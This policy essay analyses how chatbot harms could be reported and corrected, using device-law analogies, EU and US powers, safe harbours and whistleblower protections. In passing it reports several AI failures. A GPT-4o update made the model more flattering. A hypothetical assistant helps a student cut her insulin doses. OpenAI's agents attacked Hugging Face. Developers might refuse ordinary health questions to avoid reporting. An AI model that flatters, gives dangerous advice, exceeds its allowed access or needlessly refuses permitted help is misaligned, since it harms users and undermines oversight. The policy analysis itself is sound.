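An assessment of combined changes could have helped OpenAI in April 2025, since it had found each part of the GPT-4o update beneficial on its own. But if OpenAI had written a plan around the tests it was then using, the update would probably have passed, even though it made the model more flattering.

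The FDA's version of a predetermined change control plan would not suit a general-purpose chatbot as it stands. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) explains that the agency reviews the plan as part of an application to sell a device, and ChatGPT has never had such a review. A new version of ChatGPT may also answer differently on almost any subject, and a change that broad is hard to describe in advance as a specific modification.

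A legislature could require each developer to file a plan for updating its model, without requiring a regulator to approve each update. The plan would list the tests that every update must pass, including tests for failures that people have already reported, and the results that would make the developer restore the old version. Developers could release urgent corrections first and file the paperwork afterward. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so requiring approval for each one could easily delay a safety improvement.

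Deployers would need notice of changes too. IMDRF warns that a medical device can perform worse when another company changes the general-purpose model inside it. If OpenAI made its models more cautious about medicines, an epilepsy app built on one might stop answering questions it was designed to answer. The app's maker could stay on the old version, but the app would keep the fault that OpenAI had corrected. The model's developer should say what it is changing and why, so that the deployer can test the new version and switch quickly.

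### Copies that nobody can recall

None of this works for a model whose weights people have downloaded. After the GPT-4o reversal, a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have done the same with an open model. The developer could publish a corrected version and a warning, and ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove the old version. Companies that run the model for many customers would probably respond, and a law could require them to. Someone running it on a laptop might never hear about the problem.

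Hospitals also fail to update some recalled pumps, but a pump maker usually knows who bought its pumps, and nobody can copy a pump for free. The developer of an open model may have no effective way to correct it after release, so the developer has more reason to test it thoroughly beforehand.

### Who could order a correction?

In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can first discuss the problem with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers binding. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request.

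The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. A fault that affected millions of users might qualify, but one death probably would not. Article 93 is about models, while the fault in a chatbot may lie in its memory, filter or system instructions, and it is unclear how far the Commission could go in ordering changes to those.

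No US federal agency has a comparable power over general-purpose chatbots. The FDA can order recalls only of products it regulates, such as devices. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum for deceiving customers, and required the company to delete face-recognition models built from photos uploaded to its app, Ever. Bringing a case like this would be a slow way to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

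State law offers little more. California's SB 53 provides for fines, not recalls. Someone injured by a violation of SB 243, the state's law on companion chatbots, can ask a court for an injunction, and a judge might also order changes to a chatbot if a state sues. Both routes require a lawsuit, so until a court rules, an American developer decides whether to correct its chatbot.

A new US power should probably let a regulator specify the result and leave the method to the developer. The regulator could give a company ten days to stop its chatbot from advising people to abandon essential medicines, and then run its own test. The company would know better than the regulator whether to start with an instruction, a filter or an older version of the model. If the chatbot failed the test, the regulator could order the company to block the subject, and to withdraw the model only if blocking failed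 too.

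## Who should report to whom, and with what penalties and protections?

The company that runs a chatbot is best placed to report serious harm, and if it uses another company's model, it should have to tell that company too. Users, relatives and clinicians should be allowed, but not required, to report. Most published proposals combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, but they disagree about how much to make compulsory, who should receive the reports, and how far to protect a company that reports promptly.

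### Where the proposals differ

Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 US reporting systems, including those for vaccine reactions, near collisions of aircraft and data breaches. They propose a short list of events that the main developers would have to report, while users and companies that build on the models could report voluntarily. The list could expire on a set date, so that legislators would have to reconsider it as new harms appeared.

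The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has a similar plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Reporting would be mandatory for some events, including deaths, and voluntary for near misses. This approach suits chatbots better than a list designed around catastrophes, such as the one implied by Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). That industry body's brief is about large-scale dangers such as biological misuse and loss of control.

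GovAI wants to make more reports compulsory. It recommends seven changes to existing laws:

1. cover near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigation of serious cases;
4. identify more reliably which agent did what;
5. specify the data that developers must keep;
6. pilot safe harbours, which shield those who report promptly from some penalties or liability;
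7. make developers plan and carry out fixes, and share the lessons across the industry.

These recommendations respond to break-ins by AI agents. The last three would work equally well for chatbots, but requiring reports of every near miss would not, because a popular chatbot may give thousands of bad answers that hurt nobody.

After studying nine industries, Wei and Heim set out seven choices for designing a reporting system, without recommending a single design: the system's aim, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The aim affects most of the other choices. The threat of fines discourages people from admitting mistakes, so Wei and Heim suggest that a country that wants both learning and accountability may need two systems.

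AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA is most powerful before a product goes on sale, when it can block the sale, and that its ability to act drops significantly afterwards. A vigilance law for chatbots would copy only the weaker, post-sale powers, so it would need penalties large enough to matter to a very rich company.

The experts who advised California's governor in 2025 also favoured combining compulsory and voluntary reports. They suggested that developers could be exempt from compulsory reporting if they tested enough before release and published a summary. That seems a mistake, since the main reason for vigilance is that testing misses problems.

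### Who reports when two companies are involved?

The roles in American device law have fairly close counterparts among chatbot companies and their customers.

| Device role | Chatbot counterpart | Suggested duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer** | The developer, such as OpenAI or Google | Report to the regulator, investigate and correct |
| **Importer** | A deployer that sells a chatbot built on another company's model | Report to the regulator and the developer |
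| **Hospital** | A deployer that gives people a chatbot it bought, such as a clinic or university | Report deaths to the regulator and the supplier, and serious injuries to the supplier |
| **Doctor's practice, patient or relative** | A clinician in private practice, a user or a relative | None, but they may report to the regulator or either company |

Suppose Harbour, an invented start-up, sells universities a study assistant built on an OpenAI model. A student with diabetes tells the assistant that insulin is making her gain weight, and over two weeks it helps her cut her doses. She ends up in intensive care. On Monday 1 March her sister emails the conversation to Harbour.

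Most people would probably do the same. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. The sister may not even know that OpenAI made the model. If OpenAI alone had a duty to report, her email might never lead to a report.

Under deadlines borrowed from device law, Harbour would have 10 work days (until 15 March) to tell OpenAI and 30 calendar days (until 31 March) to report to the regulator. OpenAI's 30 days would start when it received Harbour's notice. If a nurse at the university's health centre learned what had happened, the university would have 10 work days to tell Harbour. All the reports should carry the same case number so the regulator doesn't count one injury three times.

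Harbour has the conversation and the system instructions it wrote. If the cause was an instruction to support whatever the student decides, OpenAI's report can be short. But suppose a fitness app and a recipe app built on the same model have each also received one complaint about insulin. Each company has seen only one case. If all three notify OpenAI, it will have three cases and can correct the model for everyone. Deployers should therefore notify the developer even when the fault looks like their own.

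Gailmard and colleagues would let companies like Harbour choose whether to report. That would spare many small firms some work, but Harbour holds evidence that nobody else has. It also sells the assistant under its own name, which generally makes a company the manufacturer under EU device law. There is a good case for requiring Harbour to both report incidents and investigate its own product, while leaving OpenAI to test and correct the model.

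If Harbour switched between several developers' models, it would notify the developer whose model had produced the answers. In a case like Bowen Wan's, with no separate deployer, OpenAI would file the only company report.

Her parents could also have reported her death directly to a regulator, if one had been collecting such reports. CSET argued in 2024 for including reports from the public, and found only two organisations actively collecting them. Users could report through a link inside the chatbot, but relatives of someone who has died may have no access to the account, so they would need a public form.

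### Which agency should receive the reports?

| Recipient | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Health regulator**, such as the FDA | Staff who already read reports of injuries | No clear authority over chatbots that aren't devices, and little experience of fraud or violence |
| **Consumer-safety agency**, such as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission | Experience with ordinary products and complaints from the public | Unclear authority over software, and little knowledge of language models |
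| **AI office**, such as the EU's | Knowledge of how developers test and change models | Few clinicians, and little practice with individual injuries |
| **Body without enforcement powers**, such as NASA in aviation | People are less afraid to report to it | It cannot order a correction |

People who write about AI incidents often cite NASA's reporting system for aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cannot use the reports to punish them. Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting and note that it has received more than two million reports since 1975.

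Copying the system has proved difficult. NASA also runs a version for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies might be equally reluctant. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

The aviation system also gives pilots who report a mistake some protection against losing their licence. An engineer at OpenAI doesn't need that protection, having no licence to lose, and is more likely to worry about being fired or sued by the company. A NASA-style body could still be useful for reports of near misses and reports from worried staff, but compulsory reports of deaths should go to an agency that can demand evidence and order a correction.

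In the EU, the AI Office is the obvious recipient for reports, since it already receives them about the most capable models. It would need more clinicians to judge cases like Wan's. The United States has no obvious recipient. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on federal oversight and reporting introduced in July 2026. However, a law about frontier risks could easily leave out injured users.

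Gailmard and colleagues favor extending existing reporting systems where possible and sending reports to the agency with expertise in the subject. This works well for a faulty medical device, but less well for a chatbot that discusses both insulin and investments, which fall under different agencies. A single point of contact would help. The US Coast Guard runs one for several kinds of emergency, passing reports of ecological damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and reports of railway accidents to the railway regulator. Without a single point of contact, companies could face something like the American rules on cybersecurity incidents, where Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies.

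Congress could have the FDA receive health-related chatbot reports without declaring chatbots to be devices. This would also make reporting easier for clinicians, because American privacy rules let doctors give patient information without consent to a public health authority that the law authorises to collect it. A new AI office might not qualify unless Congress said so. But the FDA already has too few staff to check device recalls, so it would need funding for the extra work. The US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the government's current AI testing centre, had a budget of only $10 million in 2024.

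### What would make a company report?

A company that thinks only about money will weigh the cost of reporting an event against the risk of hiding it. Suppose it expects a report to cost $C$ in lawsuits and lost customers. If it stays silent, there is a chance $q$ that someone will find out, and the company will then pay $C$ plus a fine $F$. Reporting is cheaper if

$$C < q(C + F), \quad \text{or} \quad F > C\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

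If $C$ is $20 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine must exceed $180 million to make reporting cheaper. Under California's SB 53, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so reporting would be cheaper only if the company thought the chance of discovery was above 95%. Real companies also consider ethics and their reputations, but the example supports the AI Now Institute's complaint that rich technology companies treat fines as a routine expense. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover is much harder to ignore.

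Inspections and reports from staff would raise the chance of discovery. If that chance were 50%, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough to make reporting the cheaper choice. A safe harbour would lower the cost of reporting. If it cut the cost of an honest report from $20 million to $12 million, the fine needed at a 10% chance of discovery would fall from $180 million to $100 million.

Proposals for safe harbours differ in what they would protect. Gailmard and colleagues would shield a company from punitive enforcement if it reported promptly and openly, unless it had been wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 think-tank proposal, suggests protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. It also proposes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

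A law could protect a company that reports an injury from fines, keep its report out of court, or cancel its liability for the injury. Cancelling liability would go too far, since Wan's parents could lose their claim just because OpenAI had reported the injury on time. American vaccine makers have broad protection from lawsuits, but people injured by vaccines can claim from a compensation fund, and chatbot users have no such fund.

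Keeping reports out of court is more reasonable. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. Federal law already bars the use of a hospital's device report in a private lawsuit, unless the hospital knew the report was false. Manufacturers' reports have no equivalent protection.

A company's own account can be used against it. OpenAI has said it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites this as a sign of "alarming gaps" in OpenAI's safety, security and monitoring. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that their clients should say less. Some firms also keep fewer records, which would make a later investigation much harder.

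Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that a well-designed system would reduce the risk of litigation, because a company could show that it had learned from incidents and made improvements. That may be true of a company that acts on the reports, but if a company received 50 reports about insulin and changed nothing, those reports would be evidence of its negligence.

The law should probably protect the analysis that a company writes for the regulator, but not the underlying facts. Families could still obtain the conversations, test results and internal emails through the courts. The protection should end if the report is knowingly false or late, with an exception to the lateness rule for old events that a company finds by searching its own records, as Becton Dickinson did.

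### Staff who speak up

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no more detail about the reasons.

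The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three say that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also write that they fear the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

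These accounts don't include what the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. A reporting law could prevent some such disputes by stating what staff may tell an investigator. An FDA inspector has a legal right to read a device maker's file on a reportable event, so an employee who hands it over is not leaking it, but METR had no comparable right.

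Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed which whistleblowers are eligible for protection. The law's special protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They would not cover a customer-support worker who saw the company ignore an email from a dead user's parents. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, so it would protect this worker if ignoring the email became illegal.

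Fear of being identified is a major reason people don't report, and Wei and Heim note that it persists even when reporting is anonymous. Anonymous reports are also hard to follow up. It would be better for the regulator to know the reporting employee's name and keep it from the company, although in a small team the company may guess who reported.

### Objections and replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome for developers and deployers and might not produce much useful information. He would prefer to focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities.

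The burden on a small firm would depend on what it had to report. Harbour would have to file a report only if someone was seriously hurt, and OpenAI would do most of the technical work. Quarterly statistics on dangerous answers would take more work, and the law could exempt small deployers from filing them. It should still require them to report deaths, because a start-up's companion app may attract unusually vulnerable users.

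A law that uses vague terms or counts every sad conversation could produce useless reports. But some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting can change companies' behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. When states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A chatbot law would need equally careful wording, or a company might call a death "user misuse" and not report it.

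American free-speech law limits what a government can make a company say. Courts are more likely to accept a requirement to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, as long as the requirement is not unduly burdensome. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech. Requiring a chatbot company to report a date, a model version and an injury should be much safer from legal challenge. Requiring it to say whether the chatbot had "manipulated" the user would be riskier, because that is a contested judgment. Companies should have to report what the chatbot wrote, and the regulator should characterise it.

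Developers might also block health questions to avoid reporting on them, as they might if chatbots were classified as medical devices. Regulators could watch for this by requiring large developers to publish how often their chatbots refuse a standard set of ordinary health questions. If reports fell while refusals doubled, the chatbot would not necessarily have become safer or more useful.

Privacy is harder to protect, because the best evidence is often an intimate conversation. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three advocacy groups, would stop government bodies from compelling access to chat logs without a wiretap warrant. Read literally, it would also stop a safety regulator from requiring death reports to include the conversation.

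It makes sense to require a warrant when the police want to read someone's chatbot conversations, but it would be strange to require one when a family has asked a regulator to investigate their daughter's death. The law could let the user or the family consent to sharing the conversation. Without consent, the company could send only the messages needed to explain the event, with names removed. The law should bar the regulator from passing any messages to the police without a warrant, because people might otherwise stop telling chatbots about drug use or suicidal thoughts.

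Winters and colleagues would rely mainly on liability, not on reports of individual events. Their bill treats chatbots as products and makes a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. "Provider" includes anyone who creates a chatbot, distributes it or makes it available, so the injured student could sue both Harbour and OpenAI. The bill also requires providers to publish, at least quarterly, risk information covering deaths, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use.

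Unlike a report to a regulator, liability can compensate the student, and it gives companies a reason to prevent injuries without waiting for an agency to notice a pattern. But she would have to prove that the chatbot caused her injury. Many people would never sue, and companies sometimes settle on confidential terms, so the next family may not learn of the danger. Strict liability could also make chatbots more cautious than a reporting duty would, since the provider would pay for every injury but gain little from the people its advice helped.

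Reporting and liability can work together, as they do for many medical devices. A court could treat reports as evidence that a company knew about a danger. But greater liability would also give companies more reason to hide injuries, so a legislature that adopted the bill would need larger fines for hiding reports or stronger protection for companies that file them.
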